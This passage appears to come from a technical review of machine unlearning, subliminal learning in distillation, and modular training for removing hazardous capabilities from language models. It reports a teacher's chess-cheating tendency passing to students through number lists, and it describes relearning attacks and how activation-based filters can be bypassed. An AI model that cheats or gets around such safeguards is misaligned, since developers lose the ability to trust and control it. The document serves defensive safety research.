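Tang and colleagues also tested whether transfer requires a shared starting point, and found that it can happen without one but is usually much weaker. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. When the teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the probability typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two models had different initial weights and had been trained on their data in a different order, 19% succeeded,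 with a typical rise of 0.8 percentage points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model that favoured cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and a Llama student did so in a few percent.

The gap narrowed when the student wrote the text and learned from the teacher's probabilities. A preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs that Tang and colleagues tried. This happened partly because the teacher still gave animal words a raised probability after they had removed animals from the text, and the student learned to match it. When they left animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply. Filtering only the text therefore misses part of what the student learns from.

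A developer who is weakening a model cares more about skills than about harmless traits such as a fondness for owls. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that skills can pass in the same way. They trained teacher models in four unusual behaviours or abilities, then trained students, starting from the same original models, on filtered and unrelated data.

| What the teacher could or would do | Student's training data | Teacher | Student | For comparison |
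|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the outputs of a small random network (variance explained) | Word lists and general answers, with probabilities | 92% | 38% | 27% for the best linear rule |
| Count letters in a list of words | General answers, text only | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answer in French after a female name | Number lists, with probabilities | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0% after a male name |
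| Cheat in a chess game it can't win fairly | Number lists, with probabilities | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% before training |

The first skill was new to the student, which could hardly produce an answer in the right format before training. The student learned this skill only from the teacher's probabilities. Training on the teacher's text taught it only the format. The French trigger did transfer through text alone, but less often and with a dataset 50 times as large. Letter counting, which the student could already do a little, improved from text alone. When the student came from a different model, it didn't improve at all.

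Dubiński and colleagues call these results an existence proof. They used some settings that strengthen the transfer but that developers wouldn't normally choose, such as training only the attention part. But real distillation uses more varied data, which might strengthen the transfer further.

### A student meant to lack something

Suppose a developer wants a student that knows no virology, and so distils on text without any. If the student starts as a pruned copy of the teacher, it may begin with much of the virology already in its weights, and training on other subjects could make that knowledge usable again. A pruned student also shares many of its weights with the teacher, which puts it close to the condition in which subliminal learning is strongest. None of the experiments on subliminal learning used a pruned student, and the derivation above assumes that the two models differ only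 slightly, so the size of the risk from subliminal learning is unknown.

Starting from random weights avoids the first problem and should reduce the second. It is also the closest practical equivalent of the compact, nearly ignorant systems that Drexler proposed. But it gives up most of distillation's efficiency, because the student needs much more training to reach a useful level and boomerang distillation no longer works. Starting from a small model from another family would be a compromise, provided that it doesn't already know the hazardous material.

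The developer can also limit what the teacher supplies. Generated text seems to carry less than probabilities do, and a low temperature less than a high one. If the student does learn from probabilities, the filter should cover the tokens in the loss as well as the words in the text. All of these precautions make the student a worse copy in general. (A later section covers another approach, in which the developer suppresses the skill in the teacher first and distils afterwards.)

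Hazardous knowledge is probably harder to pass on by accident than a preference. Virology consists of many separate facts, and no experiment has yet shown a body of real knowledge passing to a student through unrelated text. Flaws in the teacher's behaviour are a larger worry. A company might distil a replacement because its full model has started to cheat or deceive, and the chess result suggests that such a tendency can pass to the student even if the training data contains only numbers. Reading the data wouldn't reveal the flaw, so the company would have to test the student for it directly, ideally alongside a second student trained in the same way from a teacher without it.

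## Cutting one capability out of a finished model

The best reason to derive a weaker model, rather than fall back on an older one, was that the derived version might lack only a single hazardous skill. Researchers call the removal of a capability from a trained model *machine unlearning*. The developer collects a *forget set*, which is text that draws on the unwanted capability, and a *retain set*, which is text that draws on the abilities worth keeping. The model should end up doing badly on the forget set and as well as before on the retain set. Here the developer starts with a model that nobody designed for the purpose. (The next section covers models built with a removable part.)

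Most methods fine-tune the model to minimize a sum of two losses,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the retained abilities count. The retain loss is often the usual prediction error on the retain set. The simplest forget loss is the same error on the forget set with its sign reversed, so training makes the model worse at predicting that text. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) points out that these losses pull against each other. An explanation of how viruses enter cells could appear in either set, and the forget loss would then push down the probability of words that the retain loss pushes up.

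### Knowledge with two uses

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) ranks biological knowledge by how hazardous it is. Ordinary coursework, such as what mitochondria do, is at the bottom, and instructions for making a weapon are at the top. Expert knowledge, such as reverse genetics, a set of techniques for reconstructing viruses, is in between. The 3,668 WMDP questions test this middle level because publishing questions about the top level would help attackers. Removing the middle level from a model should also remove much of the more hazardous knowledge that builds on it.

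But the middle level also has good uses. WMDP, for example, covers the engineering of viral vectors, which gene therapy relies on. Even coursework has this problem. A neuron that helps the model explain how a virus enters a cell may help it answer both an exam question and a hazardous one, so deleting it would make both answers worse. Li, Pan and colleagues didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge, because they weren't sure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

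Estimates of how many neurons matter to both the forget set and the retain set vary widely. *SIMU* (2025) tested OLMo-1B, a small open model, on forget and retain sets that closely resembled each other, and found 1,768 neurons that mattered only to the forget set and 14,968 that mattered to both. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) made a similar comparison using facts about invented authors, and found that most of the neurons it selected for the forget set would not have been selected for the retain set. The two papers select neurons differently, so their counts aren't comparable. A developer would have to measure the overlap for each model and domain.

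Changing fewer neurons doesn't necessarily do less damage. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* trains a small network to turn down selected neurons. In a test on real-world knowledge, selecting a fifth as many neurons made the model forget less. It also lowered the model's general score from 0.418 to 0.354, because the network turned those neurons down harder.

Removing a capability sometimes damages what the developer wanted to keep more than what they wanted to remove. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) describes attempts to stop models from reproducing particular works, using training text selected by an automatic search. Llama-3.1-8B lost more than half of its ability to reproduce the works it was supposed to keep, while forgetting of the targeted works improved by at most 28.9%. Of the six models tested, only the largest, OLMo-3-32B, consistently forgot more of the targeted works than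 of the works it was supposed to keep.

### Deleting the neurons a skill uses most

Ordinary pruning protects whatever the calibration text uses. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, turn this around and delete the neurons that a chosen skill uses more than everything else does. Their score for neuron $n$ is

$$\mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}}, n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}}, n) + \epsilon},$$

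where $I(D, n)$ is the neuron's average absolute activation on dataset $D$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron averages 2.0 on code and 0.5 on other text, while another averages 3.0 on both. They score about 4 and 1. Deleting the first neuron would mostly hurt coding, even though the second one responds more strongly to code.

The procedure, which they call selective pruning, repeats three steps:

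1. Run both datasets through the model and score every feed-forward neuron.
2. Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores.
3. Score the remaining neurons again in the pruned model, because other parts of a network sometimes take over the work of a deleted one.

Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove coding from several families of models. The forget set was code from GitHub, and the retain set was the Pile with most of its code filtered out. They measured how often the model's top guess for the next token was right. In OPT-6.7B, reducing this accuracy by about 35% on code also reduced it by 5% on other text, and reducing it by about 80% on code reduced it by 20% on other text. When perplexity on code rose 64-fold, perplexity on other text doubled.

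The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between the accuracy lost on code and the accuracy lost on other text at any stage of pruning.

| Neurons deleted | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

All the gaps are large, so these models have neurons that specialize in code. But an assistant that has lost a fifth of its accuracy on ordinary text would be a poor product, so the milder cut is more realistic. That cut might weaken coding more than the 35% suggests, since one wrong token can stop a program from running. Pochinkov and Schoots didn't ask the pruned models to write programs.

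The skills that most need separating may be the hardest to separate. Removing Python while keeping other programming languages worked less well than removing code while keeping general text. Virology probably overlaps with the rest of biology much as Python overlaps with other programming languages, so it may be similarly hard to remove on its own.

Training also seems to affect how easily a skill can be removed. OPT and Galactica were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and Pythia wasn't. Skills were hardest to separate in Pythia, although Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to spread each skill over more neurons and make it harder to remove. The models differ in other ways too, so this is only a hint that developers could make a skill easier to remove later by changing how they train the model.

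Unwanted behaviors may be easier to remove than skills. Deleting 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in Llama-2-7B reduced the share of its test outputs that were toxic from 1.5% to zero, while its MMLU score fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. However, the model produced few toxic outputs to begin with.

Similar scores work in image models. *PruneForget* (2026) uses one to shrink a vision model and make it forget in the same operation. In image generators, *Forget-It-All* (2026) got the best results from pruning one of the feed-forward matrices, while pruning attention either ruined the pictures or left the unwanted concept in place.

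All of these methods need a forget set that captures the capability, though removing text that a model has memorized word for word may not require one. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads that a general language task didn't need, and the models reproduced fewer memorized passages. Removing heads at random sometimes eliminated more of these passages, but it cut GPT-2-XL's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 61% to 20%.

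### Intervening while the model runs

Selective pruning did much worse when Li, Sun and Weng (2025) tested it on Gemma and Llama models in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*. They could remove school mathematics and keep Python, but when they tried the reverse, the output became nonsense after they deleted only one neuron in ten thousand. They attribute this to neurons that both skills share. The retain set may also have contributed, because school mathematics problems protect much less of the model than the broad sample of text that Pochinkov and Schoots used.

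Li, Sun and Weng propose two methods that leave the weights alone and need no training. With Neuron Adjust, the developer first records each neuron's typical input on the forget set, with mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$, and on the retain set, with $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$. If a value $v$ that comes up later fits the forget set better, the method will probably replace it with

$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r\, \frac{v - \mu_f}{\sigma_f},$$

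which is a typical value for the retain set, flipped around its mean. The better $v$ fits the forget set, the more likely the replacement. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on code and 0 on mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1 on each. A value of 3 then has a 98% chance of becoming −1. The neuron can still do its other work, since values that fit the retain set stay as they are.

The other method, Key Space Detection, uses the activations of all the neurons in a feed-forward layer together. Prompts that require the same skill produce similar activation patterns, so the developer can draw a box around the patterns from the forget set. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box extending 15 standard deviations either side of the mean held nearly all the mathematics prompts, and no coding prompts fell inside until it extended past 20. If a new prompt falls inside the box, the software stops the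 model and returns the message "Your query is not valid."

With two boxes, Li, Sun and Weng blocked both skills in Llama-3-70B:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 47.5% | 8.1% |
| MBPP (Python) | 61.1% | 0.5% |
| MBPP+ (Python, stricter) | 51.1% | 0.5% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.9% | 64.8% |

Key Space Detection is the most selective method in this section, but it doesn't remove the capability. The model can still do mathematics, and anyone with the weights can run it without the check. The method should therefore be grouped with the classifiers around Fable 5, though it checks the model's internal activity rather than the text. Setting it up for Llama-3-8B takes under 15 minutes on one graphics card, but it could block harmless prompts that fall inside the box.

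Neuron Adjust changes how the model computes its answers, and removing one capability with it did more damage to others. Li, Sun and Weng used it to remove each of seven languages in turn from Llama-3-8B. It worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also seriously damaged at least one other language.

### Scrambling the model's view of hazardous text

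Researchers most often compare new unlearning methods with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced along with WMDP. RMU trains the model so that hazardous text produces a meaningless running vector partway through the layers. With $h_\theta(x)$ for the vector at the chosen layer and $h_0(x)$ for the same vector in the original model, the losses, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes them, amount to

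$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2,$$

where $x_f$ and $x_r$ come from the forget and retain sets, $u$ is a random direction chosen at the start, and $c$ sets the length. On a question about reconstructing a virus, the later layers receive something close to noise. On ordinary text, they receive nearly the same vector as before.

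Li, Pan and colleagues originally used a variant called CUT. It pushed the vector along the difference between the model's representations when told it is a novice at a hazardous topic and when told it is an expert, rather than in a random direction. The table shows results on two open chat models for CUT and for selective synaptic dampening, which is related to selective pruning but shrinks weights instead of deleting neurons. Guessing would score 25% on every test.

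| Model | WMDP, biology | WMDP, cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after dampening | 55.2% | 34.0% | 41.5% |
| Zephyr-7B after CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% | 45.8% | 72.9% |
| Yi-34B after CUT | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.0% |

After correction for guessing, CUT left Zephyr with 11% of its hazardous biology score and 96% of its MMLU score. Dampening left it with 75% of the biology score and 49% of the MMLU score, so it reduced general knowledge proportionally more than hazardous knowledge.

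CUT still had trouble with entanglement, as the choice of retain set shows. Li, Pan and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts for the retain set, but general encyclopedia articles worked better because text too similar to the forget set taught the model the hazardous material again. The retain loss therefore did little to protect the subjects closest to the hazard. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for a related problem, which is that it disturbs the running vector without regard to which features also serve harmless knowledge.

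The direction $u$ doesn't have to be random. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced it with a direction associated with truthfulness, and the models became more truthful on a standard test while still unlearning. This suggests that RMU steers the model away from its knowledge rather than erasing it.

### What a low score shows

Li, Pan and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. This reasoning suits a model that never learned the material, but a low score is weaker evidence after unlearning, because a model whose later layers receive noise will guess whether or not the knowledge is still in its weights. The pruned Llama scored no better than chance on MMLU but recovered most of its score after some general training,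 so a low score may not mean that the knowledge is gone.

To check for hidden knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the right answer from the running vector at each layer. It did only slightly better than guessing. They concluded that CUT does more than mask the knowledge, and in 2024 they made the same claim of robustness for RMU. But the classifier can find only what the model has already computed. CUT updates the weights of three layers, so the others are the same as when the model could answer the questions.

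WMDP scores also don't show how unlearning affected the model's answers to harmless questions close to the hazard. *Harmonizing Multi-Objective LLM Unlearning via Unified Domain Representation and Bidirectional Logit Distillation* (2026) therefore has the model answer cyber questions in its own words, scores a harmless neighbouring subject separately, and uses another set of hazardous questions to test prompts designed to get past the unlearning.

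### The relearning test

A relearning test checks whether a weakened model still has knowledge it doesn't use. The tester trains the model further on the forget set and measures how quickly the capability returns. Any model can learn a subject from enough text, so the speed means little without a comparison. The best comparison is with an *oracle*, a model trained from scratch on the same data minus everything about the unwanted capability. If the weakened model relearns much faster than the oracle learns, the capability was only suppressed. If they learn at about the same speed, the capability was removed as thoroughly as if the model had never learned it.

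Suppression may be enough for a model that stays on the company's servers, as long as users can't fine-tune it. Li, Pan and colleagues proposed unlearning mainly for this case, with the full model reserved for approved researchers. If the weights are published, the capability has to be actually removed, because the developer can't prevent further training.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that even perfect behaviour doesn't guarantee that a capability has been removed. They trained small models from scratch so that they would know exactly what data each had been trained on. In the language experiment, a model with 100 million weights was trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the capability to forget. The oracle was trained only on the English. In the arithmetic experiment, a model with 300 million weights learned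 all four operations, with multiplication and division as the capabilities to forget. The oracle was trained only on addition, subtraction and ordinary text.

They then trained the full model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both sets until the two models were almost indistinguishable. No unlearning method that works on outputs could achieve a better result. Yet the full model relearned Korean, or multiplication, much faster than the oracle learned it. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same outputs learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The outputs matched in both cases, so the difference must come from what remained in the full model's weights.

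### Distilling a suppressed model

A developer with a finished model doesn't have an oracle, so Lee and colleagues used a suppressed version of the full model instead. They suppressed the capability in three ways: with the reversed prediction error, RMU, and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token the same probability on the forget set. MaxEnt reduced accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1.3%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. They then used the suppressed model to teach a student of the same size that started from random weights.

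The student trained on all the original kinds of text, including Korean. But on Korean text it learned to match a teacher whose predictions were useless, so its own became useless too. In every case the student relearned the missing capability more slowly than its teacher did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as the oracle. This held even when Lee and colleagues tried a range of training settings and counted only the one that restored the capability fastest.

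The result is consistent with research on subliminal learning, which suggests that a student's starting weights affect what it learns from a teacher. A student with unrelated weights can learn only from the teacher's outputs, and those apparently revealed little of the hidden skill.

A student trained from a poor teacher is less durable. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher scored 62% on addition and subtraction after RMU, and still scored 6.8% on multiplication and division. Its student resisted relearning better than the teacher did, but was further from the oracle than the students of the other methods.

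This procedure still requires substantial retraining, since the student in the main experiments took as many training steps as the original model. It does reduce the labelling. Filtering the original data means finding every document about the unwanted subject, while the suppression step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the data. *DUET* (2026) simplifies the suppression step by prompting the teacher to act as if it had forgotten the subject, then trains that behaviour into a student's weights.

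### Paying for durability

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues tried damaging the suppressed model instead of starting again from random weights. Their method, UNDO, mixes the suppressed weights $\theta$ with random noise $N$,

$$\theta' = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

and then distils the suppressed model into this damaged copy until it recovers at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set or runs out of data. Here $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage and $\beta$ the strength of the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 that draws a noise value of 0.2 becomes $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.06 \times 0.2 = 0.212$. Most of the change comes from shrinking the weight, and $\beta$ made much less difference than $\alpha$.

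They measured durability on a scale from the suppressed model to the oracle. With $P$ for performance on the forget set after relearning,

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{oracle}} - P_{\text{suppressed}}}.$$

If the suppressed model returned to 80%, the oracle reached 20% and the UNDO model reached 35%, then $R$ would be 0.75. In the language experiment, durability rose roughly in proportion to the amount of repair training, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. In the arithmetic experiment, $\alpha$ had to be at least 0.55 for a meaningful gain. At its strongest, UNDO matched the oracle's durability with 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train from scratch. Two existing methods designed to resist relearning did well at first but got worse with longer training.

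The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and tested it on the biology and cyber parts of WMDP. UNDO made both RMU and MaxEnt more durable, but with $\alpha = 0.25$ the MMLU score fell from 55% to 49%, a loss of a fifth of the model's score above chance. Other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. Heavier damage lowered MMLU further, to 37% at $\alpha = 0.35$ and to chance at $\alpha = 0.6$.

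Lee and colleagues blame insufficient training. They could afford to distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of what Google used to train the model. The small models at $\alpha = 0.6$ needed 20% to 35% of their original data to recover. A large developer could afford much more, but nobody has yet shown that the method removes hazardous knowledge from a large model at an acceptable cost.

A company that already plans to distil a smaller model could unlearn the capability first at little extra cost. However, in the UNDO experiments, the copies that stayed closest to the suppressed model relearned the capability fastest. This is another reason not to start the student as a pruned copy of the teacher if the removal has to last.

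## Building a model with a removable part

Unlearning is difficult largely because ordinary training spreads a capability over weights that also support other capabilities. A developer can instead decide during training where the capability will be stored. Training on hazardous text then changes only a reserved part of the network. The developer can later delete that part with almost no computation, while approved users keep a version that includes it. Most of these methods have to start with the original training run, but one adds the removable part to a finished model.

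### Controlling where a model learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the technique behind most of this work. At each step of ordinary training, the model predicts some text, and the software calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. These numbers are the gradient, and the software uses them to adjust every weight. Gradient routing adds a mask that blocks some of the adjustments, depending on the text. In its simplest form, the update to a weight $\theta_j$ on a text $x$ is

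$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta\, m_j(x)\, \frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial \theta_j},$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The mask $m_j(x)$ is 1 if the text may change the weight and 0 if it may not. For a text on virology, it would be 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for all the others.

Cloud and colleagues tried the idea on a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs the images. Images of the digits 0 to 4 could shape only the first 16 numbers, and images of 5 to 9 only the last 16. They then trained a separate network to reconstruct the images from the last 16 numbers alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every 0 to 4.

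In a test on a language model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues let the word "California" train only one of the numbers in the running vector in 13 of the model's 20 layers. After training, that number was also closely tied to "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they hadn't routed those words. They call this effect *absorption*. Once part of a network specializes in some of a subject, the network tends to learn the rest of the subject there too.

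Absorption may give gradient routing an advantage over the simpler method of leaving hazardous text out of the training data. Researchers treat this filtering as the standard to match because a model can't store text it never saw. But a model trained on filtered data learns normally from any hazardous documents the filter misses. With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from those documents may still end up in the reserved part.

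Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. They added extra neurons, steered what the model learned from certain words in those stories into the added neurons, and deleted these neurons after training. They then gave the model a very short round of repair training. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method removed the ability better than filtering did.

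### Reserved neurons and heads

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the hazardous subject. How the model trains on a text depends on the text's label:

| Text | Parts of the model that run | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
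| Labelled hazardous | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Text labelled hazardous can't change the ordinary weights, so whatever the model learns from it goes into the reserved ones. When the model trains on text labelled harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

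The original method blocked the error signal at the outputs of neurons. This distorted the updates to weights that were still supposed to learn and let hazardous text change some weights outside the reserved part. SGTM calculates the whole gradient normally, then discards the part for the protected weights.

The main experiment used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Wikipedia's topic classifier assigned 3.7% of the text to biology. In each layer, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. For comparison, they trained two models on filtered data. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment.

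At any given level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at predicting biology text than either filtered model. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, it did better than the strictly filtered model but worse than the weakly filtered one, so it kept some neighbouring knowledge that strict filtering lost. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6% (Shilov and colleagues also give a figure of 5%), so a developer would need slightly more computation to reach the same general performance.

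In a relearning test, all of each model's weights were then trained on an equal mix of biology and other text. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to predict biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would have to supply about two thirds of that amount. RMU, which scrambles the running vector on hazardous text, resisted relearning for only a seventh as long as SGTM. Part of SGTM's resistance may come from the model being slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared the SGTM model with partly trained filtered models of equal general ability, it did no better than the weakly filtered one in the later stages of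 relearning.

All of these results measure how well the models predict text. The models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP. Biology on Wikipedia also probably makes up a larger share of the data than truly hazardous material would.

### Why mislabelled text matters

Training sets are so large that developers have to label them with classifiers that use little compute. Shilov and colleagues cite one that caught 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. Filtering with it discarded over 8% of the training data. A less aggressive filter would keep more useful text but also let more hazardous text through.

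Research on deliberately corrupted training data suggests that the number of bad documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as the model and its training set grow. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, larger models need more accurate filters.

To see how SGTM copes with missed text, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the capability to remove. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. With a fifth of it unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without any mask. After they deleted the reserved part, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these numbers *leakage*:

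$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

A filter that missed the same text would have 100% leakage, because the model would learn from all of it normally. In the 64-million-weight model, SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more, which suggests that the method may work better at larger scales, though even the largest model compared was tiny.

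Absorption seems to explain the low leakage. Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of text would change each part of a trained model without masks. Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights, even without a label directing its updates there.

This robustness came with a larger loss of general ability than in the Wikipedia experiment. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was only about as good at English as the filtered model had been after 80% of its training. A developer with nearly perfect labels might therefore prefer to filter, unless approved users need the removable capability.

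### A separate module for each domain

SGTM produces one full model and one reduced one, but a company might want to give virologists one set of capabilities and security researchers another. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method for this called GRAM. It keeps the ordinary feed-forward part of each layer as a core and adds a small module for each hazardous domain. With $h$ for the vector that enters the feed-forward part, the output is

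$$\mathrm{Core}(h) + \sum_i m_i\, E_i(h),$$

where $E_i$ is the module for domain $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Unlike in a mixture-of-experts model, no router chooses modules token by token. The developer decides which ones a user gets, and four modules allow 16 combinations.

When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from this text, but the rest of the model learns from it only part of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Letting the rest of the model learn more often improves its grasp of virology but makes virology knowledge harder to remove. On general text, training sometimes switches on a randomly chosen module so that the core works equally well with or without it.

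In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialized code. For comparison, they trained five separate models on filtered data, one for each combination of capabilities they wanted to test, which took five times as much computation.

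A variant's *compute ratio* in a domain is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match the variant's performance there. If an ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and a variant predicts virology text as well as that model did after 4,000, the variant's compute ratio for virology is 0.4. The ratio should be close to 1 for the domains a user is meant to have and low for the others.

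GRAM's variants performed close to the filtered models on general text, on the domain each variant kept, and on the domains it lacked. They also resisted relearning about as well as the filtered models when Roland and colleagues fine-tuned them on about half a million tokens from each missing domain. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt, the unlearning method that makes a model's predictions uniform on hazardous text. Half a million tokens represents an attacker with few resources, and Roland and colleagues expect that a larger effort would recover some ability even from filtered models.

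GRAM's main advantage over filtering appeared when Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels. The compute ratio for the missing domains was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM, and absorption probably explains the difference. The ratio can be well above zero even for a model that knows no virology, because a virology paper consists mostly of ordinary English and general science, which the model can still predict.

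Roland and colleagues suggest that this matters less in larger models, where more of the progress on a domain comes from knowledge specific to it. With complete labels, the compute ratio for missing domains fell under both GRAM and filtering as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, while general performance held up. They could run each method only once at the two largest sizes.

Roland and colleagues tested a simpler method. They trained a model on general text alone, then trained a LoRA adapter (a set of small added matrices) for each domain. This worked about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete and one adapter was in use at a time. When they switched on all four adapters, performance fell in every domain, while GRAM's modules worked well together. With half of the labels missing, the adapters did no better than filtering. Adapters might therefore suit a developer who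 has good labels and whose users each need only one restricted domain.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

The methods described so far are no help to a company that has already trained its model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, propose a way to add a removable part to a finished mixture-of-experts model. They call it REX, and it works in five steps:

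1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text, by the largest margin. Copy them, and scale down the originals to between 30% and 70% of their strength.
2. Train the experts and the router on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the copies, and general text changes only the original experts, with the copies unavailable.
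3. Delete the copies, then apply RMU to some of the remaining experts to suppress the hazardous knowledge still in the model.
4. Put the copies back and fine-tune the whole model to follow instructions.
5. Delete the copies again before releasing the public version.

The first step chooses experts by how much more often they are picked for hazardous tokens than for general ones, which avoids copying experts that are used heavily for all kinds of tokens. An expert picked for 12% of hazardous tokens and 4% of general ones would rank above an expert picked for 30% of both.

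During the second step, an extra loss steers hazardous text towards the copies. Let $z$ be the average share of the router's weight that goes to the copies. For Qwen3.5-35B, an open model with 256 experts per layer, the loss was $6\max(0,\ 0.75 - z)$ on hazardous text and $\max(0,\ z - 0.02)$ on general text. It therefore penalized the router whenever the copies got less than 75% of the weight on hazardous text or more than 2% on general text. Another loss trains the router not to pick the copies at all for general text.

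Moving knowledge into a removable part takes far less training than building a new model. Moving the biology knowledge in Qwen3.5 took 164 million tokens of hazardous text and 109 million of general text, followed by one pass through the hazardous text for RMU. For cybersecurity, where much less text was available, the move took only 12 million tokens.

The table shows what each stage did to Qwen3.5 before the instruction training.

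| Version of Qwen3.5 | WMDP, biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Copies deleted, before RMU | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Copies deleted, after RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| Copies put back after RMU | 80.8% | 80.1% |

Jin and colleagues' main result comes from comparing the last two rows. Deleting the copies lowers the biology score by 48.4 points and the MMLU score by 2.9. The model that remains scores 50.8 points lower than the original model on biology and 5.2 points lower on MMLU.

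After the deletion alone, the model kept 65% of its original above-chance biology score, so RMU caused most of the reduction. Jin and colleagues argue that the hazardous knowledge must be in the copies, because putting them back restores the score. But before RMU changed three early layers, the model scored 62.9% with only the original experts. When the copies are put back in those layers, most hazardous tokens pass through the copies and may avoid the scrambled experts. Later layers of the public version could therefore still hold much of the knowledge.

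However, the copies do hold some of the biology ability. Jin and colleagues tested this on another open model, Intern-S2, by comparing deletion of the copies with deletion of the same number of original experts chosen at random. The biology score was 64.3% after deleting the copies and 78.9% after deleting the original experts. The two deletions had almost the same effect on MMLU.

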